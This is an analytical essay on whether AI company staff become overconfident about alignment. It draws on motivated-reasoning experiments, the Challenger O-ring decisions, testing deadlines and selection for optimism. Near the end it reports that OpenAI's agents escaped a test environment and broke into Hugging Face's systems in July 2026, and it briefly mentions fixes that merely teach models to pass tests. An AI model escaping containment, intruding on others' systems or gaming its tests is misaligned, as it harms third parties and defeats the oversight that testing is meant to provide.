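Researchers can separate wishes from beliefs more cleanly by assigning people a side at random, because the two sides should then start with the same beliefs on average. Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein described such experiments in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997). Pairs of students played the two sides in a lawsuit based on a real case, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Both students read the same file and tried to agree on a settlement. Each also privately guessed what the real judge had awarded, with a small bonus for a close guess.

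When students knew their side before reading the file, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged about $18,600 higher than the defendants'. When they learned their side only after reading, the gap was about $6,900, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 28% to 6%. Most of the bias therefore seems to have come from how students who already had a side took in the evidence as they read, and paying them to be accurate afterwards didn't undo it.

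Kunda reports a similar pattern in Philip Tetlock's experiments. Telling people that they would have to justify their judgments made them less biased if they were told before they saw the evidence, but not if they were told afterwards. Employees of an AI company know which side they are on before they see any test results.

Auditors' situation is closer to that of AI developers. A company pays an accounting firm to check its accounts, and investors rely on the firm's verdict. After a series of US financial scandals, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) proposed in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. They called this moral seduction.

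Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, examined whether working for one side changes what people privately believe as well as what they say. Participants played the buyer or seller of a fictional company, or an auditor working for one of them, and all valued the company from the same information. The auditors then gave private estimates, knowing that they would earn more the closer they came to the judgment of impartial experts. These estimates still leaned towards the client. Because the private estimates closely matched the public ones, Moore and colleagues concluded that the participants believed their own biased assessments.

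*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), an article for managers by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, reports figures from studies of this kind. In one, the private estimates of the sellers' auditors averaged 30% more than those of the buyers' auditors. In another, 139 professional auditors from one of the largest US accounting firms judged several ambiguous accounting cases. They were about 30% more likely to find that a company's accounts followed the rules if they imagined that the company had hired them than if they imagined working for another firm that did business with it.

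The clients in these experiments were imaginary, and nobody's career depended on the answer. Staff at an AI company stand to gain or lose far more, which could make their bias larger. But they also know more about their subject than students know about lawsuits, and they will probably learn of some of their mistakes. An AI researcher who thinks a misaligned model could kill people also has a stronger reason to be accurate than any laboratory bonus for accuracy provides. These experiments support the claim that working for a company can change what its staff sincerely believe, but they can't show how large the effect is at OpenAI or Anthropic.

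### How well the findings replicate

Many well-known results in psychology have failed when other researchers repeated the experiments. A large project repeated 100 studies published in 2008, 97 of which had reported a significant effect. According to *Replication Studies*, only 35 of those 97 effects (36%) appeared again, while about 89 should have if the original effects had been as large as reported. Several classic studies of motivated reasoning are much older and used the same loose standards.

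The basic finding has held up better than this record suggests. Hutmacher and colleagues write that researchers have reproduced it repeatedly, with different topics and methods, and call it stable and robust. The evidence is clearest for how people evaluate information, which is also what matters most for interpreting test results. The evidence that people selectively remember what suits them is weaker, since a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others) found only a small average effect.

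Researchers still dispute the theory's claim that people revise their beliefs more after good news than after bad. Critics argue that the experimental designs can produce this pattern even when nobody is biased. Hutmacher and colleagues call for more systematic replication of the core findings, so it is safer to rely on the direction of the effects than on their size.

Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from motivated reasoning. The review cites a study in which clinical psychologists preferred information that fit the diagnosis they already had in mind. Some studies find that people who are better at scientific reasoning are less biased, while others find that they use their skill to defend what they already believed. Paying people to be accurate and telling them about their biases can both help somewhat. If these findings carry over to AI companies, employing excellent researchers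 isn't enough to show that a company's judgment is sound.

### How wishful thinking spreads in a group

A release decision involves many people, whose biases might reinforce each other or cancel out. The economist Roland Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) uses a mathematical model of wishful thinking in organizations to show how they could reinforce each other. In the model, people feel good or bad now about what they expect to happen later. Someone who receives bad news can face it, or can ignore it and stay hopeful but keep putting effort into a failing project.

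Whether someone is better off in denial depends on what everyone else does. Suppose ten engineers are working on a project with a hidden flaw. Each engineer who keeps working on it spends effort worth $2,000 and adds $10,000 to a loss that all ten will share equally. One of them, Priya, sees a warning sign. If she ignores it and keeps working, she loses $3,000, which is her $2,000 of wasted effort plus her $1,000 share of the loss she adds. If she faces it, she stops working but dreads the loss the others are causing. Say that dreading a loss is half as bad as suffering it.

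If the other nine also face the facts, there is no loss to dread, and Priya does best by facing them too. If all nine ignore the warning, she will lose $9,000 whatever she does. Dreading that loss is as bad as losing $4,500, so she feels better off ignoring the warning and paying the $3,000. If six ignore it, the dread is as bad as losing $3,000, so facing the facts and ignoring them feel equally bad. The same group can therefore end up with everyone facing the facts or everyone in denial, and in either case nobody has a reason to change alone. Bénabou calls this "mutually assured delusion".

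Denial spreads this way only if other people's denial makes things worse for the person who knows the truth. If Priya's colleagues were overoptimistic about a project that was merely disappointing, their extra effort might still benefit her, and she could face the facts more easily. The truth is hardest to face when colleagues are about to do something harmful and won't listen.

An AI researcher who suspects that her company's model is misaligned has a use for that knowledge if she can delay the release. If the company will release the model anyway, she can do little with the knowledge except worry, so she may be tempted to deny the problem. The theory also implies that denial spreads down a hierarchy, because a boss's delusions hurt employees more than an employee's delusions hurt the boss. A confident chief executive could therefore make the testing team more confident without giving any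 orders.

The group in Bénabou's model also treats dissent inconsistently. Its members would agree beforehand to protect people who bring bad news, because they would want to hear it in time. Once they are in denial, they would rather a dissenter kept quiet, because she threatens their peace of mind.

The model depends on dread and denial, which nobody has measured at an AI company. Hutmacher and colleagues also caution that research on motivated reasoning still lacks the well-defined concepts that formal models need. Staff at AI companies have options that Priya doesn't. They can resign, go to the press or move to a rival, and each of these makes unwelcome knowledge more useful. The model is best read as a reason to doubt that adding reviewers always reduces bias, since ten reviewers who work together may be little better than one.

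### What people inside the companies report

Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote publicly that working at an AI company badly distorts how safety researchers judge what is true. He said they have incentives to do work that improves the company's products and to avoid thinking too hard about how a method that already works might eventually fail. They also tend to trust what they can see over abstract arguments, and to overrate what insiders know. He thought colleagues placed too much value on their company moving faster and winning, and that this was especially bad at Anthropic.

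Of these, the incentive not to think about how a working method might fail is the closest to motivated reasoning. People who yield to it may never have a warning to explain away, because they never look for one. In the worked example, this would be like the staff choosing a test that caught fewer misaligned models.

Gao suggested a way to check his claim. He said that typical company employees often underestimate both how quickly AI will improve and how alarming the alignment failures will be, and he doubted that this was a coincidence. If their errors were random, they would overestimate the failures about as often. Another participant replied that many people outside the companies had also underestimated AI progress. That objection is fair, so the errors would show that employees' jobs distort their judgment only if employees did worse than outsiders.

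Another reply argued that company employees could equally say that the online community where Gao was writing, which worries a great deal about AI, distorts its members' judgment in the other direction. Gao agreed that it does to some extent, though he thought the community was much closer to the truth. Someone else suggested that staff may call their released models very aligned partly because they compare them with much worse versions the public never sees. That would make them overconfident even if they didn't care about money or winning.

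Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, wrote about these pressures when he left Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, in November 2025 to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. He put the chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future at 10% or more, and he expected to be more worried about misalignment than most of his new colleagues. He knew that working there might change his views, because people tend to absorb the opinions around them. He planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed, but he didn't want to promise never to move closer to his colleagues' views, since they might be right.

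Carlsmith also decided to accept shares in Anthropic, at least at first. In reply to a critic, he acknowledged that staff who own shares could lose a lot of money by deciding in favour of safety, and that this could bias their safety evaluations or simply give them different interests from the rest of the world. A large shareholding could therefore make someone overconfident about safety, or willing to take a risk they recognise. Carlsmith weighed the conflict against what the money could do for charity, his family and his own freedom, and said he might give up the shares later if his role changed.

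Another Anthropic employee with shares told the same critic that, when he argued internally for things that would cost the company money, he didn't notice the value of his shares affecting him at all. Someone replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The research supports this reply, since the auditors in the experiments also believed their estimates. This doesn't show that the employee was biased, but he would have reported the same thing either way, so outsiders can learn very little from his report.

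The same employee thought his friends at work, his stable and respected job and his reluctance to hurt people's feelings biased him far more than his shares did. This fits a view that Hutmacher and colleagues discuss, that people are most prone to motivated reasoning when the evidence threatens their sense of who they are. A researcher who joined a company because it promised to be careful may find it painful to conclude that it has been careless, even if he has given all his shares away.

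These accounts are evidence that thoughtful employees take the pressure seriously. They don't show that the pressure made any particular alignment assessment wrong, and Carlsmith was writing before he started the job. Some of the people who write about such pressures are unusual in that they thought about the conflict before anyone accused them of it and published their doubts where colleagues could read them. Their less reflective colleagues may be more biased, or may just have less to say about the conflict.

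## What do deadlines do to safety testing?

Even staff who weigh evidence fairly need time to gather it. Schedule pressure is the push to finish testing by a fixed date, whether or not more testing is needed. It can lead staff to run fewer tests. It can also lead them to interpret the results more leniently, because a bad result would mean missing the date.

Running fewer tests makes a release riskier, but it doesn't by itself make anyone overconfident. In the earlier example, a model had a 1.5% chance of being misaligned if it passed the alignment test twice and a 5.9% chance if it passed once. A company that dropped the second test would still be well calibrated if it lowered its stated confidence that the model is aligned from 98.5% to 94%, but overconfident if it kept the old figure. Lenient reading of test results is harder to correct for, because staff who explain away half the flags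 believe the risk is 5.9% when it is 14.3%.

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is the best-documented case of both problems. On 28 January 1986, a seal in one of its booster rockets failed on a cold morning, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, published the memos and testimony behind the decision to launch.

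### Whoever works last loses the time

NASA had promised that the shuttle would make spaceflight routine and cheap. It flew nine missions in 1985, scheduled 15 for 1986, and aimed for 24 a year by 1990. The Commission found that the nine flights had already strained the system and that NASA probably could not have managed 15.

Each group preparing a space shuttle flight relied on the previous group's work. When a customer moved a satellite to a different flight, several groups had to redo their work, which delayed crew training, the last step. Crews normally started in the simulator 77 days before launch. By January 1986, forecasts showed that later crews would have much less time than they needed. The astronaut Henry Hartsfield testified that, without the Challenger accident, somebody would soon have had to delay a launch because the crew wasn't trained.

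Alignment testers at an AI company are in a similar position, because they can't finish assessing a model until other staff finish training it. If training overruns and the release date stays the same, the testers have less time. Anthropic describes its releases as continuous and overlapping, so its testers may also still be working on one model when the next arrives. NASA had the same difficulty when staff who had once prepared one flight at a time had to prepare several at once.

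Deadlines may also affect people who have no commercial stake in the result. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked to target dates for reviewing new drugs since the 1990s. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched up just before those dates. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the FDA's strongest safety warning.

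Few drugs are withdrawn, so these figures are very uncertain, and the true ratio for withdrawals could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff also disputed the data. If the pattern is real, reviewers may have run out of time, given doubtful drugs the benefit of the doubt, or both, but the study doesn't show which.

### How NASA came to accept damage to the seals

Each of the shuttle's boosters was a stack of steel segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint. Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected a layer of putty to keep hot gas from touching the rings at all.

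In 1977, a pressure test showed that the metal parts of the joint bent apart instead of closing as the designers had expected. This loosened the backup ring. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wanted a new design, and a memo in 1978 warned that hot gas could leak and cause a "catastrophic failure". Thiokol's engineers didn't think the bending would cause serious trouble. The Commission found no reply to the memo or to a stronger one a year later.

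The shuttle then began to fly, and the rings came back damaged.

| Flight | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a first ring | Reviewers did not discuss it before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Gas had damaged first rings in two joints | Accepted erosion of up to 0.090 inches, because a ring with a 0.095-inch cut had sealed in a laboratory |
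| January 1985, the coldest so far | Soot had got past first rings, and heat had reached a second ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | One first ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and gas had eaten into the second | Marshall imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every later flight |

The analysis had put the most damage that could occur at 0.090 inches, but one flight had nearly twice that much. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, that the analysis was probably wrong for other joints too. He replied that his team had found a specific cause. They thought the compressed-air test of that joint had used too little pressure to reveal that the first ring wasn't sealing, so they raised the pressure.

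But higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, through which jets of hot gas could reach the rings. In the first nine flights, engineers had found only one damaged ring in the joints between segments. After the test pressure rose to 200 pounds per square inch, more than half of flights had damage there. Both NASA and Thiokol knew about this side effect, and having a largely correct explanation for the damage probably made it easier to accept.

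Schedule pressure and slow work also kept NASA and Thiokol from finishing tests. NASA wanted an answer on the O-ring damage by May 1984, and Thiokol gave its final response 15 months late. One engineer on Thiokol's small O-ring team began an October 1985 report with "HELP!" because colleagues kept delaying the work. NASA's Marshall center and Thiokol had disagreed for years about how far the joint opened, and the test meant to settle the question was still unfinished when Challenger launched.

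Warnings also got shorter as they moved up the organization. In February 1985, Thiokol and Marshall prepared an 18-page analysis that identified cold as a possible cause of the damage. For the top-level review, it was cut to a single chart that didn't mention temperature. In December, Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. The engineer Brian Russell told the Commission he had recommended this "because I was asked to do it."

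### The night before the launch

Forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at launch. The rings had never flown below 53°F (12°C). In a bench test the previous year, a ring at 50°F had failed to spring back against the metal within ten minutes, though it needed to seal in a fraction of a second.

Thiokol's engineers explained their worries to NASA by telephone on the evening of 27 January and recommended waiting to launch until the rings were at 53°F or warmer. The Commission reconstructed the call from the accounts of people on it. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared using a cold ring to pushing a brick instead of a sponge into a crack. He couldn't quantify the danger when asked, and someone else pointed out that soot had got past a ring on a flight at 75°F.

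Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and that under it NASA might have to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague argued again for delay. A senior manager then asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching.

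Lund said later that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that a rocket was ready to fly, but that the night before the Challenger launch he felt he had to prove it wasn't, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." No one could have proved that. Even in the launch the next morning, only one of the six joints of that type failed.

Reversing the burden of proof can change a decision without changing what anyone believes. Suppose Lund thought there was a 70% chance that the joints would hold. He would have said no if launching required showing that the rocket was safe, and yes if stopping the launch required showing that it was unsafe. Neither answer would have been overconfident, but launching would have been a terrible gamble.

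The overconfidence arose among more senior officials. Marshall's director heard on the evening of the 27th, before the main call, that some people at Thiokol were worried about the seals. At about five the next morning, his managers told him that experts at Thiokol and Marshall had settled the matter in favour of launching, and he saw Thiokol's signed recommendation. The launch director and three other senior officials said they hadn't known of Thiokol's objections. By the time Thiokol's approval reached the top, it no longer conveyed the company's doubts. Something similar could happen at an AI company if a testing team's qualified judgment reached the chief executive as a recommendation to release, without its caveats.

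NASA and Thiokol also made an error that night that pressure only partly explains. They looked at the temperatures of the flights with damaged rings, found damage at both 53°F and 75°F, and saw no pattern. But they left out the flights without damage. Rings were damaged on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer and on all four flights at 63°F or colder. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. The engineers who opposed the launch didn't compare flights with and without damage either, but they had only a few hours to prepare their charts, and someone might have made the comparison with another day.

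The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to please a major customer. The senior manager who led the private discussion said NASA's remarks hadn't made much difference to him. Given the experiments in the last section, his denial is weak evidence either way.

### Normalization of deviance

According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission concluded that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Managers who knew were gambling with the astronauts' lives, while those who should have known but didn't were overconfident.

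The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that most of those who approved the launch were sincere. She thought they were misled by the normalization of deviance, in which an organization comes to treat a warning sign as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, contrast her account with the more familiar idea that bad managers weigh lives against money and choose money. In Vaughan's account, nobody had to break a rule. Marshall's managers followed a procedure each time they waived the launch constraint, and each successful flight gave them another reason to think the procedure worked.

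Her account fits the years before the accident better than the last night. From 1981 to 1985, NASA kept widening the range of damage it considered acceptable, and reviewers asked mainly whether new damage was within past experience. By the last night, several of those who knew the rings best no longer thought the risk was normal, and managers overruled them.

The physicist Richard Feynman compared the two groups' risk estimates in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Feynman noted that management's figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

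Successful flights could not have settled this disagreement. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a shuttle. The chance of that was about 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were, so the record favoured the managers by less than 1.3 to 1.

Feynman gathered these figures after the accident, when engineers may have been more pessimistic than before, but the shuttle's full record supports their estimates. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, even though it redesigned the joint after the first loss. The chance of losing two or more was about 39% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and around one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000.

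When a shuttle returns safely but damaged, engineers can easily count the flight as a success and miss evidence of a design flaw. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a joint's design is flawed. A sound joint would show damage on 2% of flights and never fail. A flawed one would show damage on 30% of flights and destroy the shuttle on another 1%. If the shuttle returns with a damaged joint, the chance that the design is flawed rises to 79%. But if the engineers record only that the shuttle returned, their estimate falls slightly, to just under 20%.

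Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people judge such cases in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Participants read about a manager of an unmanned spacecraft who had taken shortcuts, including skipping a review to save time. Some were told that the mission succeeded, some that it failed, and some that a fault appeared but did no harm because the spacecraft happened to be facing the right way. Those who read about the lucky escape rated the manager much as those who read about the success did, although the luck had nothing to do with his decisions.

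In another of their experiments, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a storm. Those who had heard about earlier drives through storms without damage were more willing to take the risk. The participants weren't running real missions, but some in the first study worked for NASA.

Feynman compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving one turn makes the next seem safer. The comparison is a little unfair because NASA's managers, unlike a roulette player, had to estimate their odds, and a long safe record should make anyone somewhat more confident. But they gave that record too much weight when the O-rings kept coming back burned.

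### How much testing time do AI companies allow?

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to assess its newest models, instead of the months they once had. Testers had six months with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, a much more capable model. The newspaper spoke to eight people who knew about the testing, one of whom said that testers had discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after two months.

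OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Some testers had also complained that they were assessing earlier versions of a model than the public received. OpenAI said the versions were basically identical.

We can roughly estimate how much faster testing would need to be to make up for a shorter deadline. Suppose testers take 60 days on average to find a dangerous behaviour, with the same chance of finding it each day until they do. They would have a 95% chance of finding it in six months and an 11% chance in a week. If automation made their search ten times as fast, their chance in a week would rise to 69%. They would need to search about 26 times as fast to have the same chance in a week as in six months.

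| Length of search | Chance of finding the behaviour if it exists | Chance that it exists if testers find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 95% | 1.2% |
| One week, ten times as fast | 69% | 7.2% |
| One week | 11% | 18% |

The last column assumes a 20% chance, before testing, that the model has the behaviour. A week of searching without finding it would barely reduce that chance, so a company that was as confident after a week as it would be after six months would be badly overconfident.

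Automation speeds up some work more than other work. A company can run thousands of test conversations at once, but it can't observe a model on a five-day job in three days. Staff also need time to think of failures they weren't looking for, to fix a model, and to check that the fix didn't just teach it to pass the test. The number of days is therefore a poor measure of how good the testing was, and companies have no common way of reporting testing time. Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that competition shortens the time companies spend trying to break their own models, but they give no measurements.

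Some later evidence suggests that deadlines do not always cut testing short. OpenAI paused its long-running model while staff wrote new tests, and it will give outside assessors weeks or months for their work. But those assessors will examine how OpenAI tests its models in general, which is easier for a company to allow than several more weeks with a model that is due for release.

### Are AI companies drifting in the same way?

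Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies show the same four mechanisms that preceded the Challenger disaster, the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. The mechanisms are production pressure, false assurance from past success, organizational structures that keep information from decision makers, and oversight that loses its independence.

The argument about false assurance is the most convincing. When a model passes its tests and causes no disaster after release, its developer can take this as evidence that both the model and the tests are good. The next, more capable model then starts with more trust, which makes it harder to argue for stricter testing. OpenAI's claims about GPT-6 Astra partly fit this pattern because it judged the model against its predecessor. However, Astra did better than its predecessor, whereas the damage to NASA's O-rings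 was growing. Even so, a company that asks only whether a new model is better than the last one is treating the last one's failures as acceptable.

Barkett and colleagues also argue that the burden of proof in AI has shifted from those who want to release a model to those who want to wait, as it did at NASA. The claim may be right, but the works they cite are weak support for it. Most are about policy or the theory of AI races, including the mathematical model described earlier, and none is a study of how a company decided on a particular release.

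Critics who accuse AI companies of secrecy point to safety researchers who left and said publicly that products had come before safety. These researchers may have misjudged the evidence, and people who were content with their company's decisions had less reason to speak. AI companies also publish more of their own bad results than NASA's managers passed up to headquarters. For example, Anthropic told investors that its safety tests may be getting weaker, and OpenAI publishes examples of its models misbehaving.

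The argument about oversight is stronger. AI companies mostly write, run and enforce their own tests, and outsiders struggle to build the same expertise. Similarly, Boeing employees did much of the safety work on the 737 MAX that the company's regulator was meant to oversee.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is consistent with drift but doesn't prove it, since companies learning under difficult conditions might also revise their policies and lose staff. They also accept that an AI failure is harder to define and measure than a burned O-ring, and that AI companies know far more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. They reply that awareness won't help if the organization stays the same.

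In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in has been cited as a sign that the danger is real, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had come to treat warnings as normal. To show that, we would need to know whether its staff had seen smaller escapes before and accepted them. OpenAI paused some of its model work afterwards, which looks like the opposite of normalization. But NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center also imposed a constraint on shuttle launches after its worst warning, then waived it for six flights in a row. So the pause matters less than whether OpenAI fixes the cause before it resumes or finds reasons to accept it.

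Anyone who studies accidents also has to allow for hindsight. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of historical events and told some of them how each had ended. Those who knew the ending thought it had been more predictable than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. The O-ring warnings look overwhelming when an investigator gathers them in one chapter, but at the time they were spread over eight years and competed with other problems for attention. The NASA official who signed the 1983 waiver told the Commission that people in the program had considered the boosters among the least of their worries.

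This objection doesn't apply to all of the evidence. The engineers wrote their memos before the accident, and the flight data available on the night of the call showed a link between cold and damage. Thiokol's first recommendation, which was correct, also came before the launch.

The lack of a comparison group is a more serious problem for Barkett and colleagues. They chose their three cases partly because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they say the cases can't show how often drift ends in disaster. If 900 of 1,000 organizations came to tolerate small violations, and 1% of organizations had a disaster whether or not they tolerated violations, investigators would find drift in nine out of ten disasters even though it had caused none of them. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found these patterns in every industry it covered, from oil to healthcare.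 If drift is that common, finding it at an AI company is weak evidence that the company is close to an accident.

Drift could still make the company overconfident, since NASA's trust in the rings would have been unjustified even if Challenger had landed safely. Barkett and colleagues suggest looking at whether companies rewrite their safety policies after new safety evidence or after a rival's move, but in 2026 incidents and rival releases often came within weeks of each other, so the timing might not show which one prompted a rewrite. It would be more direct to list the anomalies that a company's staff found before each release, how they explained each one, and whether the explanation held up on the next model. Assessors inside a company could compile this list without waiting for an accident.

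## Do AI companies end up staffed by optimists?

Selection for optimism can make a company overconfident even if none of its staff distort the evidence. Hiring, self-selection and departures may leave it with people who are less worried than others in the field who could have done the same work.

Suppose 900 engineers could do safety work at a company, and there is a 20% chance that the company's next model will be seriously misaligned. A third of the engineers put the chance at 10%, a third at 20% and a third at 30%, so their average estimate is correct. The least worried are three times as likely as the most worried to take a job at the company, and they are less likely to leave over the next two years.

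| | Engineers who say 10% | Engineers who say 20% | Engineers who say 30% | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who could do the work | 300 | 300 | 300 | 20% |
| Those who take the job | 90 | 60 | 30 | 16.7% |
| Those still there after two years | 81 | 48 | 15 | 15.4% |

In a hypothetical company, engineers who put the risk at 10% make up more than half of the remaining staff, though they are only a third of the field. None of the staff changed their estimates after joining, so teaching them to avoid motivated reasoning would not bring the average back up to 20%.

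### Do organizations fill up with similar people?

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed in 1987 that organizations become more uniform over time. People apply to places where the staff resemble them, organizations hire applicants who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit leave. He called this process attraction, selection and attrition, and expected it to eventually make an organization inward-looking and slow to change.

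*Personality and organizations* (Schneider, Smith and colleagues, 1998) tested the idea on about 13,000 managers from 142 organizations across US industries. Managers' personalities differed by organization and by industry, as the theory predicts. But with so many managers, even a small difference would be statistically significant, and people who work together for years may grow alike.

A smaller test avoided the second problem by studying people before they started work. *Do People Make the Place?* reports on people who had job offers from the same two organizations and had to choose one. If Schneider is right, those who chose one organization should differ from those who chose the other. They differed in their need for achievement but in none of the other needs the researchers measured, which is weak support for the theory.

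Other forces make organizations more varied. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, point to laws against discrimination and to evidence that mixed workforces can be more innovative and make better strategic decisions, although they have more conflict and turnover. They add that people choose occupations partly by personality, so researchers can mistake a difference between occupations for a difference in personality. Similarly, an AI company may look varied overall because it employs both worried safety researchers and unworried product engineers, even though each team is uniform.

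These studies measured personality and background, and people with similar personalities can still disagree about risk. The best evidence about AI companies comes from people who work there. Leo Gao, the OpenAI safety researcher, described something close to Schneider's process. He wrote that many people who worry about an AI catastrophe refuse to join OpenAI, and that employees who care a lot about the risk often become very stressed and leave. He thought most of them left because they felt sidelined or unhappy. He knew of only one person OpenAI may have fired for acting on such worries, and he considered that case complicated.

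Gao also gave a more ordinary explanation for why many staff don't share their leaders' fears. For most people a job is just a job, he wrote, and hiring is much harder if a company takes only those who share its beliefs. OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year he had been there. This kind of hiring would bring in people with no firm view about alignment. They would add little optimism of their own, but they may accept whatever the company concludes without challenging it.

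In a company that doubles its headcount every year, at least half of the staff have been there for less than a year. Evidence from Google suggests that new staff are the most optimistic.

### What Google's employees bet on

Between 2005 and 2007, Google let its employees bet artificial money on questions such as whether a project would finish on time. The price of a bet on each possible answer, between 0 and 1, served as the market's estimate of that answer's probability. Winnings became raffle tickets for prizes worth $25 to $100 per active trader each quarter. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, analysed the bets of 1,463 employees.

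Traders priced outcomes that would be good for Google about 10 percentage points too high. On questions with two possible answers, bets on the answer that was better for Google sold at an average price of 46%, but only about 20% paid off. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, since Google's share price more than tripled over the period. Traders were also more optimistic on days after the share price rose.

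The optimistic bias appeared only in employees' bets on matters they largely controlled, such as whether they would finish a project or open an office. Their bets on demand for Google's products and on outside events were not overly optimistic. Judging whether one's own model is aligned is closer to the first kind of question.

Newly hired Google employees were more likely than others to bet on good outcomes, while longer-serving employees were better calibrated. This suggests that people arrived optimistic and became less so, as one would expect if optimists are keener to join. It fits less well with the idea that staff become more optimistic the longer they stay. Google was growing almost as fast as Gao's OpenAI. It had 5,680 employees at the end of 2005 and 10,674 a year later, so at least about 47% of its staff had joined during 2006.

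The optimistic bias in Google's prediction markets also shrank over time. But the questions were all settled by the end of the quarter, so traders who had been too optimistic found out within three months. An alignment researcher who is too optimistic may not find out for years, if ever, so experience may not correct her in the same way.

Optimism can also spread after people join. Using Google's seating records, Cowgill and colleagues found that employees who sat close together made similar bets. Google moved its staff about every 90 days, and employees' bets became similar only after they started sitting near each other, so the company had not simply seated like-minded people together. An AI company could therefore hire a balanced mix of people and still end up with teams that share one opinion.

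*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) later added data from Ford and Koch Industries. It found that Ford's employees were also too optimistic about which new car features would appeal to focus groups, while bets at Koch, which mostly concerned prices and the economy, were well calibrated from the start. Cowgill and Zitzewitz mention optimism only at Google in the abstract of the published version (2015), so the evidence from Ford may be weaker.

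At Google, project members and their friends made about 10% of the bets on their project and were more optimistic than other traders. A larger group of long-serving engineers at headquarters was less optimistic and made more money. The two groups' bets partly offset each other, and at all three companies the markets predicted better than the experts did. A company with many optimists can therefore still reach a good judgment if it pools the views of people who know the subject but don't work on the project.

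At a company-wide meeting, a senior Google executive said that the company had failed for six quarters in a row to fill an important new post, and that employees had bet heavily that it would fail. He joked that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing". Google then changed its plans for the post and filled it that quarter.

The traders were more quantitative than the average Google employee and had been there longer, and nobody could die if they were wrong about a deadline. An AI company's staff might judge danger more carefully than schedules. Even so, this is some of the best evidence of optimism inside technology companies, because the traders' stated probabilities can be compared with what happened.

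### Why people overrate the company they chose

People may overrate their employer's chances because they chose it. Van den Steen's *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (2004) shows that someone who picks the action she thinks most likely to succeed will probably pick one whose chances she overestimates. This can happen without wishful thinking, as long as reasonable people start with different beliefs.

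Suppose three AI companies are equally careful, and each has a 50% chance of handling a serious safety problem well. Each researcher rates one company's chances at 60%, another's at 50% and the third's at 40%, and which company gets which rating varies at random from researcher to researcher. Each researcher joins the company she rates highest. The staff of each company then think their own is the most careful. They overestimate its chances by ten points and rate its two rivals at 45% on average.

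A researcher who knew her ratings were partly guesswork could correct for this by marking down her favourite, but people don't usually think of their considered beliefs as guesswork. Van den Steen's agents also credit their successes to their own choices and blame their failures on outside factors. His earlier paper *Skill or Luck?* (2002) showed that this makes it harder for them to learn. An AI company that has picked the alignment method it thinks best might similarly credit the method when a model behaves well and blame odd test conditions when it behaves badly.

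This could also make staff more eager to race. In the example, they would think beating a rival raised the chance of a good outcome from 45% to 60%, when it would make no difference. Another participant in Gao's discussion thought it was sensible to want your company to win if it would use its power well, but worried that people at so many AI companies believed their own company would. Some of these people may be right, but they can't all be.

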